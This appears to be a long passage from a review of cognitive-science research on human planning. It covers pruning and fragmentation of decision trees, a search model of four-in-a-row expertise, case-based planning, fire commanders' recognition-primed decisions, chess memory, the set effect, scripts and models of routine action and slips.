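People may ignore possibilities because they are unlikely, as well as because they involve a large loss. *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* describes an experiment in which participants steered a spaceship between planets for three steps to collect points. At each step, they could choose a certain move or one with three possible outcomes, some much less likely than others. Participants ignored the unlikely outcomes and also looked fewer steps ahead. Older adults looked less far ahead than young adults, but the two groups did not clearly differ in how they pruned unlikely outcomes.

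### Splitting the task and reusing the parts

By the later rounds of the six-box game, people had solved many similar problems, so they did not need to plan each round from scratch. Huys, Lally and colleagues (2015), in *Interplay of approximate planning strategies*, looked for signs of this in a version with three to five moves and large losses of 70 pence. They found that people combined pruning with fragmentation and memoization. Fragmentation means dividing a long sequence into shorter ones and planning each separately. Memoization is a computing term for storing a result to avoid recalculating it, and here it means remembering a short sequence of moves and reusing it.

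Daniel, Schuck and Niv (2015), in *How to divide and conquer the world, one step at a time*, work through an example with five moves starting from box 5. The best sequence goes through boxes 1, 2, 5, 1 and 2 and earns −70 + 140 − 70 − 70 + 140 = 70 pence. People most often chose a sequence that earned 60 pence, the second-best result possible.

Pruning explains part of this, because the best sequence starts with a large loss and a player who stops looking ahead there never sees the gains that follow. Fragmentation explains another part. People mostly divided the task into stretches that ended with the move from box 1 to box 2, which earned the 140 pence. The first stretch of the popular sequence earned more than the first stretch of the best one, so it looked better to anyone planning one stretch at a time. Impulse is a poor explanation, because the popular sequence did not take the shortest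 path to the large reward.

People reused different sequences of moves, depending on what they had happened to do early in the game. Huys and colleagues describe these sequences as new, complex actions that a player can choose as a whole. If no useful sequence was available from the current box, people tended to move one box and plan from there.

This is direct evidence that search and recall work together within a single short plan. Someone who remembers a three-move sequence can plan three moves ahead by making one choice, so their depth is three if researchers count moves but one if they count decisions. Fimbel and colleagues suspected something similar on the Tower of London but could not confirm it.

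According to Daniel and colleagues, people divided the task almost as well as possible, saving effort while still being able to find the best option. They point out that finding a good way to divide a task is itself hard. The 140-pence reward gave players an obvious place to end each stretch, and it is unclear how well they would do without one.

### A model of four-in-a-row

With six boxes and at most 256 sequences, a player could in principle examine every sequence. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) uses a game where this is impossible. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the first to get four in a row in any direction wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ positions in which play can continue, compared with 36 positions in the Tower of London.

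To judge a position quickly, their model counts useful patterns on the board: two adjacent pieces with room to make four, two separated pieces with room to make four, three pieces with the remaining square empty, and a completed four. It also rewards pieces near the centre. Each pattern has a weight, and the score is the weighted total for one player minus the total for the other. The model adjusts the weights for the player about to move, because that player can complete a row of three and win at once, while the other player's row of three can still be blocked.

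This score is a heuristic, so the model refines it by looking ahead with best-first search, which always extends the line of moves that currently looks best. Each round has five steps.

1. Find the line in which both players make the moves that currently look best for them, and go to its end.
2. Add every legal next move, and score the position that each would produce.
3. Drop any move whose score is worse than the best one by more than a set amount.
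4. Pass the new scores back up the line, assuming that each player will choose the move that suits them.
5. Stop with a fixed probability, or begin another round.

Suppose Black has two moves, scored 2.3 and 1.8, where higher scores are better for Black. The model first examines the move worth 2.3 and finds three replies for White, which lead to scores of 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2. White would choose the reply worth 0.3, so the value of Black's move falls to 0.3. The move worth 1.8 now looks better, so the model examines it next and may return to the other move later. The model therefore searches some lines more deeply than others and does little work on moves that never looked promising.

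A model that did only this would play more consistently than people do. Van Opheusden and colleagues therefore added a random amount to every score. They also made the model ignore some patterns on each move, to represent lapses of attention, and occasionally play at random. If the model ignores a completed row of four, it may discard a winning move, a blunder that people also make.

### How well the model predicts people

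Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the model's ten parameters to each of 40 people who had played against one another, then tested it on moves they had not used for the fitting. It predicted 40.8% of these moves exactly, while a random guess would be right about 3% of the time on an empty board and about 6% on a half-full one. The model still missed most moves, although some of those were probably close choices between similar moves.

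They also compared 22 other versions of the model. Those that left out the pattern scores, the search or the tendency to overlook patterns were worse at predicting people's choices.

Response times and eye movements give the model some independent support. How much the model searched on a move correlated 0.35 on average with the time a person took over it. In a separate experiment, van Opheusden and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten players. The squares the model considered during its search resembled those the players looked at, with an average correlation of 0.54. People looked at squares where pieces might go several moves later, which would be harder to explain with a model that only scored the current position.

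Thirty people who knew the game also watched short clips of play and judged whether a human or the model had made the moves. They were right 55.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that the model plays much like people do, but the Tower of Hanoi shows that similar moves don't guarantee similar thinking.

In *Distinct Developmental Trajectories In The Cognitive Components Of Complex Planning*, Ma, Phaneuf and colleagues use the fitted model to estimate each person's planning depth. They run the model 100 times on each position the person faced, because its search is partly random. In each run, they record the length of the sequence of moves that the model rates best for both players. The person's planning depth is the average length over all runs and positions, so a depth of six means about three moves by each player.

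### What changes with practice, age and time

In an experiment by van Opheusden and colleagues, 30 people played against computer opponents over five sessions. The researchers measured players' strength with Elo, a rating system developed for chess that predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. Players gained 90 points on average between the first session and the last. On the usual Elo scale, a player who gained that much would be expected to score about 63% against a previously equal opponent.

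In the model, deeper planning accounts for 36 of these points and overlooking fewer patterns accounts for 46. Players did not get better at weighing the patterns, and slight changes in the weights lowered their total by about 7 points. The remaining points are unexplained. Planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, so the average player was looking roughly one move further ahead by the end. Players also moved faster in the later sessions, so they were not looking further ahead just by taking more time.

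Van Opheusden and colleagues found the same increase in depth among 1,000 users of a mobile app who had each played at least 100 games. These users also got better at weighing the patterns, probably because they had started with worse weights than the people in the laboratory.

Judgement of positions and planning depth improve at different rates with age. Ma and colleagues had 156 people aged 8 to 25 play 35 games each online. Participants' judgement of positions improved most between childhood and early adolescence, while their planning depth rose steadily. Among children aged 8 to 12, those who judged positions better were stronger players, and depth made no clear difference. Among adults aged 18 to 25, depth was the best predictor of strength. Older participants also took longer over their moves, so the increase in depth may partly reflect patience.

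Van Opheusden and colleagues limited 30 people to 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, changing the limit from game to game. The model's estimated depth rose by about 0.6 of a move between the shortest limit and the longest, as it should if it measures how far people think ahead. But people played no better with more time. According to the model, they also overlooked more patterns when they had 20 seconds, which cancelled out the benefit of looking further.

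The result supports using search depth to measure thinking, but makes it a weaker measure of skill. A longer search helps only if the player notices what matters in the positions along the way. Van Opheusden and colleagues offer overlooked patterns only as a possible explanation. That explanation comes from the same model that produced the depth estimate, and nobody observed the lapses directly.

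### What a depth of four to six means

Van Opheusden and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is higher than what players reported and what earlier studies found. One reason they give for caution is that the random amounts added to the scores build up along a line of moves, so the model has a fairly definite plan for the next few moves and only a loose idea of the later ones. A depth of six doesn't mean that a player knows the sixth move as clearly as the first.

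The model stops searching at random, so it often continues after it has found the move it will play. People stop when more thought is unlikely to change their minds. Van Opheusden and colleagues tried a version of the model that also stops at that point, and it gave lower estimates of search depth. How much lower depends on how sure a player needs to be before stopping, which can't be determined from the players' choices. The exact depth is therefore uncertain, but the finding that experienced players look further ahead held for a range of assumed levels of certainty.

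Kuperwajs and colleagues describe how researchers have continued to improve the model by comparing it with a neural network, a program that learns patterns from data, trained to predict people's moves in four-in-a-row. Researchers look for positions where the network predicts well and the model does not. This has led them to add a preference for certain opening moves and to change how the model plays near the end of a game. In 2026, Kuperwajs and colleagues still described the evidence that people look further ahead as they gain experience as robust, but they listed as an open question whether the patterns found in board games hold for other kinds of planning.

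An experiment they review suggests that people also look several steps ahead outside board games. Participants watched a grid of disks of different sizes scroll down a touchscreen and traced a path through them, earning more for larger disks. Their paths were consistent with planning several steps ahead. When planning became harder, participants preferred to plan fewer steps ahead or update their plans less often, rather than plan less precisely.

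### Looking further by recognising more

People may look further ahead after practice without having learned to search harder. Van Opheusden and colleagues showed board positions for ten seconds each to 19 people from the practice experiment and 19 who had never played, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. The experienced players were better at rebuilding the patterns that the model uses to judge a position.

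Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that practice improves people's memory of these patterns, so they can judge each position faster and examine more positions in the same time. If so, memory makes deeper search possible. The experiment compared people who had already practised with people who had not, so it can't show whether better recognition came before deeper search. Chess researchers have argued for decades about whether experts search further or recognise more, and in four-in-a-row practised players seem to do both.

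## When do people reuse an old plan instead of making a new one?

People tend to reuse an old plan when a new situation looks familiar, often without considering an alternative. This works well for experienced people in their own line of work. But people often fail to think of a useful plan when it comes from a situation that looks different. This habit also leads them to keep using a familiar method after a shorter one becomes available.

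### Planning from remembered cases

Leake (1996), in *CBR in Context*, tells of a father who asked his two-year-old son which way to turn at a street corner. The boy chose the way they had gone to the supermarket the day before and explained, "I have a memory: Buy donut." He had recalled a plan that worked and proposed using it again. In case-based planning, the planner also adapts the old plan to the new situation.

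The computer scientist Kristian Hammond built CHEF, a program that plans by reusing old plans, and described the theory behind it in his doctoral thesis, *Case-based Planning* (1986). CHEF produces recipes for Szechwan dishes in five main steps.

1. Retrieve a stored recipe that meets as many of the new goals as possible.
2. Adapt it by replacing ingredients and adjusting the steps that depend on them.
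3. Test the result in a simulation of the cooking.
4. If the dish fails, find out why and repair the recipe.
5. Store the new recipe, together with the problem it avoids.

Suppose the user asks for a stir-fry with beef and broccoli. CHEF has a recipe for beef with green beans, so it replaces the beans with broccoli. In the simulation, the broccoli comes out soggy because the beef releases liquid as it cooks. CHEF repairs the recipe by cooking the two ingredients separately and combining them at the end. When the user later asks for chicken with snow peas, the program predicts the same problem and starts from the repaired recipe, although the new dish contains neither beef nor broccoli. Hammond's companion paper, *Learning to Anticipate and Avoid Planning Problems Through the Explanation of Failures*, contrasts this "anticipate and avoid" approach with that of earlier planning programs, which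 created a plan and then debugged it.

Hammond's work grew out of Roger Schank's theory of reminding. Schank, a computer scientist at Yale, proposed in the early 1980s that people make sense of new events by remembering old ones, and that a memory often comes back when an expectation fails in the same way as before. In his best-known example, a man complains that his wife won't cook his steak as rare as he likes. This reminds his friend of a barber who wouldn't cut his hair as short as he wanted. In both cases, somebody declined to do a job to the extreme requested. Anecdotes like this show that a shared underlying structure can remind people of an event on a different subject, but they don't show how often this happens.

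Studies of people support some of CHEF's steps better than others. Experiments show that people adapt old solutions and store new ones, and interviews suggest that experts test a plan by imagining it and repair any problems they see. The evidence for CHEF's retrieval step is weaker, since people are much better at recalling cases that look similar than cases that work in a similar way. The research on fire commanders, chess players and students did not test Hammond's most distinctive idea, that planners index each plan by the problems it avoids.

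### Fire commanders

In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) studied how experts decide under extreme time pressure. They interviewed 26 officers who had fought fires for an average of 23 years. Each officer described a difficult incident from beginning to end, and the interviewers then went back over it to find the points where the officer could have done something else. They found 156 of these decision points in 32 incidents. By the officers' estimates, 78% of the decisions took less than a minute.

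Three of the 32 incidents came from one fire at an oil pumping station. It took almost a week to contain, and nobody there had dealt with anything like it.

| How the officer decided | Pumping station fire | Other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar type of situation | 10 | 114 |
| Remembered one particular incident | 0 | 3 |
| Compared options | 8 | 10 |
| Invented an option | 4 | 7 |
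| Total | 22 | 134 |

Away from the pumping station, officers recognised what to do at 117 of 134 decision points (87%). At the pumping station, they compared options or invented one at 12 of 22 decision points. Unfamiliarity probably explains part of this difference, but the officers there also had hours to decide and worked in groups, which would encourage comparison anyway.

In Klein and colleagues' recognition-primed decision model, an officer recognises the type of situation, which brings a usual response to mind. If there is time, the officer imagines carrying it out, then goes ahead, changes it, or drops it and considers the next one. Simon had suggested that people accept the first satisfactory option, but Klein and colleagues point out that he did not explain how people find one without generating a great many. They answer that experience makes the first option a good one.

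One officer had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who had jumped from a highway overpass and was dangling face down from the supports of a sign, with two of his crew holding her. He first thought of the standard rescue harness, which fastens from the front. He imagined turning her over to attach it and saw that this would endanger her and his crew. Next he considered a rescue strap, but it had the same drawback, and he couldn't think of another way to use it that was simple enough to explain to the crew. Then he remembered the belts firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which can be buckled from behind. He did all this in less than a minute and never compared two options with each other.

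The belt was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, so the woman slipped out of it and fell, luckily into the arms of another crew on a ladder below. The officer realised only afterwards that he could have secured her with a rope tied to her wrists. Rope had not come to mind because firefighters no longer thought of it as a main rescue tool. His mental test had also missed the problem with the belt. A planner who accepts the first workable option depends heavily on which options come to mind and on how accurately the mental test represents the situation.

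Unlike CHEF, the officers rarely started from one particular past case. Klein and colleagues asked specifically about such memories and found only three. In one of them, an officer saw a billboard near the roof of a burning building, remembered another billboard that had fallen, and moved the crowd back. The memory warned him of a danger but didn't give him a plan for the fire. Klein and colleagues think the officers had attended so many similar fires that their memories had merged into general types, or schemas, which are stored patterns whose details people fill in on each occasion.

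These results come from people's accounts of their own thinking, in a few cases more than five years after the event. An officer who considered an option for a second and rejected it could easily have forgotten it. Klein and colleagues also did not formally measure whether different coders would classify the same decision the same way. But they asked first about deliberate comparison and turned to other explanations only when they found no sign of it, so their questions did not steer officers towards recognition.

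### Do chess masters search or recognise?

Klein and colleagues noticed that their officers resembled the chess grandmasters studied by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot. In the 1940s, de Groot asked players of different strengths to think aloud while they chose a move. The grandmasters chose better moves than the good players, but did not look much further ahead or consider many more moves. They tended to pick a favourite move early and return to it repeatedly, looking further ahead each time, which de Groot called progressive deepening. The strongest players could also rebuild a position almost without error after seeing it for a few seconds.

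William Chase and Herbert Simon followed this up in 1973 with a chess master, a good club player and a beginner. Each saw a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it. The master did far better than the others on positions from real games, but lost that advantage when the pieces were placed at random, so the master did not simply have a better memory. Chase and Simon proposed that masters store many thousands of chunks, small groups of pieces they recognise as single units, and that recognising a chunk brings suitable moves to mind. Later research with more players found that stronger players do keep a small advantage on random positions. This fits chunk theory, because someone who knows many patterns will find a few of them even in a random arrangement.

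However, rebuilding a position is a different task from choosing a move, and the dispute started over this difference. In 1982, Dennis Holding and Robert Reynolds showed chess players positions with randomly placed pieces. Stronger players were no better at remembering these positions but still chose better moves when they had time to study them. They must have been doing something other than recognising familiar positions, and Holding argued that they searched further ahead and better judged the positions that would result.

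Fernand Gobet and Simon defended the role of recognition in chess skill by looking at games in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played several strong opponents at once. He had much less time per move than in a tournament but played only slightly below his usual standard. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst later checked grandmasters' games with a computer and found more errors, and worse ones, in fast games than in slow ones.

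The two results can be reconciled. If recognition supplies a good move most of the time and search catches the exceptions, a player with little time will play nearly as well on average but make more serious mistakes. Neither comparison isolates recognition, because a grandmaster with a few seconds or minutes per move can still look ahead. The evidence therefore supports a large role for recognition in chess and a smaller benefit from search, much as in four-in-a-row.

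### From working it out to remembering the answer

Fire officers and chess masters have practised for decades, so it is hard to see how their skill developed. On a smaller scale, psychologists have studied how skill develops by giving people simple problems and watching them practise.

In Gordon Logan's instance theory (1988), people first solve a problem by following a general procedure, and they store a separate memory each time they solve it. When the same problem returns, they retrieve these memories while also running the procedure, and use whichever answer comes first. The more memories they have, the sooner one is likely to come to mind. For example, suppose each memory takes between one and two seconds to retrieve, with all times in that range equally likely. One memory takes 1.5 seconds on average, the fastest of three takes 1.25, and the fastest of nine takes 1.1. The gains get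 smaller with each repetition, as they do when people practise a skill.

John Anderson and others had proposed the opposite order, in which people begin by copying an example and gradually form a general rule. *The Role of Examples and Rules in the Acquisition of a Cognitive Skill* (Anderson, Fincham and Douglass, 1997) reports three experiments that tested both ideas. Participants memorised eight facts, each giving two times for a different sport. For example, one person might learn that skydiving took place on Saturday at 5 p.m. and again on Monday at 4 p.m. The experimenters then explained that each sport followed a rule. For skydiving, the second session was always two days later and one hour earlier in the day, so if the first was on Friday at 3, the second was on Sunday at 2.

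Participants practised each rule mostly in one direction, for example working out the second time from the first, but occasionally had to use it in the other direction. Some problems were repeated and others were new. These two variations help distinguish four ways of answering.

| Method | Helps with new problems? | Helps in the unpractised direction? |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting the memorised example | Yes | Yes |
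| Stating the rule and applying it | Yes | Yes |
| Using a rule that has become automatic | Yes | No |
| Remembering the answer | No | Yes |

Anderson and colleagues found signs of all four. Over several days, participants became faster in the practised direction than in reverse, which indicates automatic rules. They also answered repeated problems faster than new ones, which indicates remembered answers. After five days of practice in the second experiment, the 22 students had forgotten 37% of the original examples but got only 3% of problems wrong, so they can't have been adapting those examples every time.

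The third experiment shows how relying on remembered answers can hurt performance on new problems. For one group, a single repeated problem made up half the practice on each rule. In the practised direction, this group took 7.6 seconds on repeated problems and 9.7 on new ones. They also got 7.7% of the new problems wrong, compared with 3.8% of the repeated ones, and sometimes gave the repeated problem's answer to a new problem. Another group practised only on repeated problems. When all three groups were then given only new problems, this group took 11.2 seconds on average, while the other two took 9.6 and 9.0. It also made more than twice as many errors, although that difference was not statistically reliable.

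Anderson and colleagues conclude that the methods overlap and that the mix changes with practice. People start by adapting examples, move on to rules, and later also recall answers from memory, so both theories are partly right. Each problem in these experiments had a one-step answer, so the results are only indirect evidence about longer plans. But they suggest that someone who has met a problem often enough will recall the solution even when they could still work it out, because recall is quicker.

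### Missing a useful case

In all these examples the old situation resembled the new one on the surface. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) examined what happens when it does not, using a problem devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they combine only at the tumour.

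Beforehand, participants read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but they are mined, and a large force would set off the mines. The general divides his army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they arrive together. In one experiment, 76% of the students who read this story and got a hint to use it proposed the solution with several rays, compared with 8% of those who had not read it. Among students who instead read a story about a parade, which had a similar solution but a less similar problem, 49% proposed it.

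In a later experiment, 27 students memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones for what they believed was a memory test. When the instructions for the ray problem then mentioned that one of the stories might help, without saying which one or how it applied, 11 out of 12 students solved it. Far fewer solved it without the hint. A textbook chapter, *Problem-Solving by Analogy*, summarises the results of this experiment and its follow-ups as success rates of 10% without the story, 30% with the story alone and between 75% and 92% with the story and a hint. Bauernschmidt repeated the procedure in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that the hint made a significant difference.

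The students who solved the problem after a hint remembered the story and could adapt it, but had trouble noticing that it was relevant. This counts against treating Schank's steak and haircut as typical, because the fortress and the tumour share the kind of structure that should produce a reminding. One participant in an earlier experiment did make such a connection by himself, saying the ray problem had reminded him of an advertisement about mending light bulbs with lasers aimed from several angles. But he also saw the link to the fortress, so it is unclear which of the two gave him the idea.

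People use earlier examples without a hint when the new problem looks similar. According to Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), novices in statistics, programming and word processing often use example problems as guides, but unprompted transfer is much rarer when the two problems come from different fields and look different. The order may also matter. Experimenters usually present the story before the problem it helps solve, but Christensen and Schunn (2005) gave people a relevant cue after they had tried a problem and failed. Participants used these cues without knowing they were connected to the problems. People may find it easier to recognize a solution to a problem they have in mind than to recognize a new problem that a known solution fits.

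A retrieved case can also mislead people. Gick and Holyoak asked 45 students to solve the general's problem themselves before they tried the ray problem. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups down a single road one after another, 10 went on to suggest spreading the rays out over time, compared with 3 of the other 21. Spreading the rays out over time doesn't work because the healthy tissue receives the same dose as the tumour. The students were told to write down every idea, including ones they later rejected, so some may have seen the flaw.

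### Keeping to a familiar method

A remembered solution can stop people from thinking of others, a tendency psychologists call the set effect. Of the students who had not read a story, 28% suggested protecting the healthy tissue, for example by making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 2% of those who had read about the fortress. The hint to use the story probably accounts for some of this difference, but the set effect also occurs without a hint.

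Abraham Luchins demonstrated the set effect in 1942 with problems about water jars. The solver has three jars, A, B and C, and must measure out a given amount by filling them and pouring between them. Luchins first gave people several problems that could all be solved by filling B, then pouring from it to fill A once and C twice. He then gave them problems like the last two in this table.

| A | B | C | Amount wanted | Result of B − A − 2C | Shorter method |
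|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | None |
| 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | A − C |
| 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 | A − C |

Most people who had practised the long method used it on problems like the one in the second row, while people who had not practised it nearly always found the short one. On problems like the one in the third row, where the long method fails, many of the practised group found no solution, although a single subtraction is enough. Using the long method in the second row does little harm, since it gives the right answer and saves looking for another method. The failures in the third row are harder to excuse, because the solver has good reason to try another method once the long one fails.

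Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Gobet found a similar effect in skilled chess players. In a study published in 2008, they asked players to find the quickest win in a position that could be won in two ways. One was a well-known five-move sequence that ends with a knight trapping the king behind its own pieces. The other was less familiar but took three moves. Many strong players found the five-move win and missed the shorter one. When the researchers changed the position so that the familiar sequence no longer worked, players of the same strength found the three-move win.

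After finding a win, the players said they were still looking for something better, whereas Simon's satisficing would suggest that they had stopped searching. An eye tracker showed that they kept looking back at the squares involved in the familiar sequence, so the solution they already had determined where they looked. The effect was weaker in better players, and grandmasters usually found the shorter win.

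## How much of everyday action runs on routine?

Roughly half of what people do in a day is routine, though the figure depends on what researchers count as a habit. People know the steps of familiar activities so well that they seldom need to plan them, and they take deliberate control mainly when the routine doesn't suit the situation. Researchers agree less on how the mind stores these routines and how to tell whether somebody is planning or following a habit.

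### The restaurant script

A person who goes out to eat doesn't have to work out that ordering comes before eating. Schank, whose theory of reminding lies behind case-based planning, proposed in 1977 with the psychologist Robert Abelson that people store such knowledge as scripts. A script is a stored sequence of events for a familiar situation. Schank and Abelson thought that each person has hundreds of them, for situations such as riding a bus or visiting a dentist. Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, set out their restaurant script like this:

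- Roles: customer, waiter, cook, cashier and owner.
- Props: tables, menu, food, bill, money and tip.
- Entry conditions: the customer is hungry and has money.
- Scenes: entering, ordering, eating and leaving, with 24 actions in all.
- Results: the customer is no longer hungry and has less money, and the owner has more.

A hungry person can plan with this script by noticing that its usual result is what they want, then meeting its entry conditions, for example by getting some money. Scripts also help people understand stories. Someone who hears that John went to a restaurant, ordered lasagne, paid and left will assume that he ate the lasagne.

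Bower and colleagues first checked whether people agree on what a script contains. They gave each of 161 Stanford students one of five situations and asked for a list of about 20 things that people generally do in it. The 33 students who described a restaurant meal mentioned 730 actions, counting repeats, and only four of these came from just one person. They most often mentioned being seated, looking at the menu, ordering, eating, paying and leaving. When the researchers split each group in half, the two halves' counts for each action correlated between 0.80 and 0.88.

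The students had similar backgrounds, so other groups might agree less. The question's wording also mattered. When Bower and colleagues asked for "a completely common, boring story", the answers varied a lot, because students tended to write interesting stories about boring lectures.

Thirty students then read ten stories about routine activities and marked where they thought each part ended. In the restaurant story, 20 of them marked a break after the customer sat down, and none marked one between the waitress coming up and handing him the menu. The students agreed just as closely on the other stories. People therefore seem to divide an activity into a few scenes made of smaller steps, much as players of the Tower of Hanoi divide a large tower into smaller ones.

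### Remembering steps that never appeared

If people use scripts to fill gaps in a story, they may later remember the added actions as part of it. Bower and colleagues gave 18 students 18 short stories that each mentioned only some steps of a script. In one, John felt ill, checked in with the doctor's receptionist and looked through some magazines, but the story didn't mention his arrival at the office. After 20 minutes on another task, the students wrote down what they remembered. When they had read only one story based on a script, 19% of the actions they recalled belonged to the script but had not appeared in the story. This rose to about 30% when they had also read one or two similar stories, such as one about a visit to the dentist.

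In a second experiment, 45 students read the same stories and half an hour later rated sentences from 1 (very sure they had not read the sentence) to 7 (very sure they had).

| Stories read from the same script | Steps in the story | Script steps not in the story | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.46 | 3.91 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 5.40 | 4.62 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 5.59 | 4.81 | 1.86 |

After two or three similar stories, the students could still tell the steps they had read from the ones they hadn't, but the difference was small. Bower and colleagues suggest that reading a story leaves a memory of its sentences and also makes the matching steps of the general script more active. As that memory fades, people rely on the script, so reading about the dentist's receptionist makes the doctor's receptionist seem familiar.

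Schank and Abelson had proposed a similar idea, which *Memory for scripts in young and older adults* calls the "script pointer plus tag" hypothesis. It holds that people store a reference to the script and a note of whatever departed from it. This fits another result from Bower and colleagues, that people remembered events that interfered with a character's goal better than they remembered routine steps.

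In all these experiments, people read stories. The results are good evidence that people have scripts and draw on them without being asked, but only indirect evidence that people use them to plan or act.

### Routine and supervision

In *Attention to Action* (1980), the psychologist Donald Norman and Shallice, who introduced the Tower of London, proposed that people carry out familiar activities using stored schemas for actions such as changing gear or signalling a turn. In their account, each schema has a level of activation, which rises when a larger schema calls on it or when the person's surroundings match the conditions for using it. A schema takes control of action when its activation passes a threshold.

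Someone who decides to drive activates the schema for driving, which activates smaller schemas for steering, stopping and overtaking. Seeing a red light then adds enough activation to trigger the schema for stopping. Schemas that need the same muscles or mental resources inhibit one another, so two incompatible actions seldom start together. Norman and Shallice called this competition contention scheduling. It needs no attention, which is why people can drive and talk at the same time.

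A second mechanism, the supervisory attentional system, can raise or lower the activation of schemas but can't choose between them directly. Norman and Shallice thought that people need it in five kinds of situation:

- planning or making decisions
- dealing with something that has gone wrong
- carrying out new or poorly learned actions
- doing something dangerous or technically difficult
- overcoming a strong habit or resisting temptation

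On this account, people plan only when no existing schema will achieve the goal. Deliberate control is slow and handles one thing at a time, so using it on a well-practised action can make the action clumsier.

### Boots in the porch

If routines run unless something intervenes, a distracted person should sometimes carry out the wrong one. The psychologist James Reason asked people to keep diaries of their absent-minded mistakes, or action slips. One diarist was walking through the back porch to his car when he stopped to put on his boots and gardening jacket, as if to work in the garden. In 1890, William James described a man who went to his bedroom to change for dinner and ended up undressed and ready for bed.

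Norman called these capture errors, in which a more frequent routine takes over from the intended one at a point where the two share steps. *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies* (Botvinick and Plaut, 2004) summarises Reason's findings that slips tend to happen when people are distracted, and at points where the previous steps or the surroundings could lead to more than one action. Both findings fit Norman and Shallice's account, since the porch leads to both the garden and the car, and someone thinking about work isn't supervising the choice between them.

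Diaries include only the slips that people noticed and bothered to write down. They also can't show how often slips happen, since nobody recorded the mornings when the diarist went straight to his car. But the form of the mistakes is informative, as it was on the Tower of Hanoi. The diarist started a sensible routine that belonged to another occasion, rather than fumbling or moving at random.

### Damage to the frontal lobes

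Norman and Shallice argued that damage to the front part of the frontal lobes impairs the supervisory system and leaves routines to run by themselves. In the Wisconsin card-sorting test, people sort cards by one feature, such as colour, and then have to switch to another. Patients with frontal damage often keep sorting by the old feature even after being told it is wrong. They also do badly on the Stroop test, in which people have to suppress the habit of reading a colour word and instead name the different colour it is printed in. When given a problem, these patients tend to skip working out what it requires.

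Such patients tend to get stuck but are also easily distracted. Norman and Shallice attribute both problems to a loss of supervisory control. Without it, a person can't stop a schema that is much more active than the rest, and when several schemas are about equally active, control passes from one to another.

This explanation is simple, but Norman and Shallice matched their theory to symptoms that the neuropsychologist Alexander Luria and others had already reported. A patient could also fail a sorting test for other reasons, such as forgetting the current rule.

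### Does a routine need a stored plan?

Norman and Shallice described schemas in words, and in 2000 Richard Cooper and Shallice turned the idea into a computer model of making coffee. The model has a hierarchy of units, with simple actions such as picking up a spoon at the bottom and larger parts of the task above them. Each higher unit activates the units below it, but only once the steps that should come first are complete. When Cooper and Shallice disturbed the model, it made mistakes like those in the diaries. It left out steps when the higher units had less influence, and repeated steps when the units competed less strongly.

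Botvinick and Plaut acknowledged that the model explained a wide range of errors, but raised several objections.

- Cooper and Shallice built the hierarchy by hand. A learner would have to know where a routine begins and ends before forming a unit for it, yet people often need to know a routine to recognise where it begins and ends.
- The model checks that earlier steps are complete, but nothing in it explains how.
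- The model needed an extra mechanism to repeat a whole subtask after doing something else, as some patients do. It also failed to reproduce the finding that omissions make up a larger share of errors in patients who make more errors overall.
- Routines vary with the occasion. A waiter may serve coffee to one regular customer with no sugar, another with one spoonful and a third with two. A single unit for adding sugar can't capture the differences, and three separate units ignore what the versions have in common.

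Botvinick and Plaut's alternative is a recurrent neural network, in which the internal state at each step influences the state at the next. Its input describes the object it is looking at and the one it is holding, and its output is one of 19 actions, such as "pick up", "pour" or "look at the cup". Between them are 50 units whose pattern of activity is the network's internal state. The network has no unit for making coffee or adding sugar.

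The network learned by producing the next action in a correct sequence and adjusting its connections whenever it was wrong. It learned four versions of a 37-step coffee routine and two versions of a tea routine, one of them 20 steps long. Botvinick and Plaut added 267 single-step examples to teach it which actions are physically possible. After 20,000 passes through this material, the network made coffee or tea 300 times without an error.

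The network's visual input doesn't always determine the right next action. A cup looks the same before and after sugar is added, so the network's internal state has to record whether the sugar has gone in. The right action after adding sugar also depends on whether the network is making coffee or tea. Botvinick and Plaut found that its internal states while adding sugar were nearly the same for both drinks, with a slight difference that kept track of which drink it was making. The same property let a retrained version serve the waiter's three customers correctly.

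Small differences in the network's internal state are easily lost. When Botvinick and Plaut added random disturbances to that state, to represent distraction, the network made errors resembling everyday slips. Larger disturbances produced errors resembling those of patients who have trouble with everyday tasks after brain damage. One kind of fault in the network therefore accounts for both the slips and the patients' errors, whereas Cooper and Shallice's model needed several.

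It also led to a surprising prediction. Although slips happen at the points between subtasks, the network makes more mistakes at the next such point if it is disturbed in the middle of a subtask than if it is disturbed between subtasks. Botvinick and Bylsma (2005) confirmed this by repeatedly interrupting people as they made coffee. This is stronger evidence than a model's resemblance to errors already on record, because the prediction was made before the test.

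### Objections to the network

Cooper and Shallice published a detailed critique of the network in 2006. Botvinick and Plaut (2006), in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, replied that Cooper and Shallice had mistaken superficial features of the program for the theory behind it, and showed how to adjust those features. Cooper and Shallice (2006) rejected this defence, objecting to several of the adjustments and pointing out that Botvinick and Plaut had not considered how the changes might affect one another. This matters because changes that each work alone may not work together in one program.

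*A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* also criticizes Botvinick and Plaut's model for its lack of goals and for how it learns. Few people learn to make coffee by repeating the same correct sequences thousands of times. Botvinick and Plaut's answer was to think of the training as the slow stage of learning, in which the brain gradually absorbs what a faster system has already picked up.

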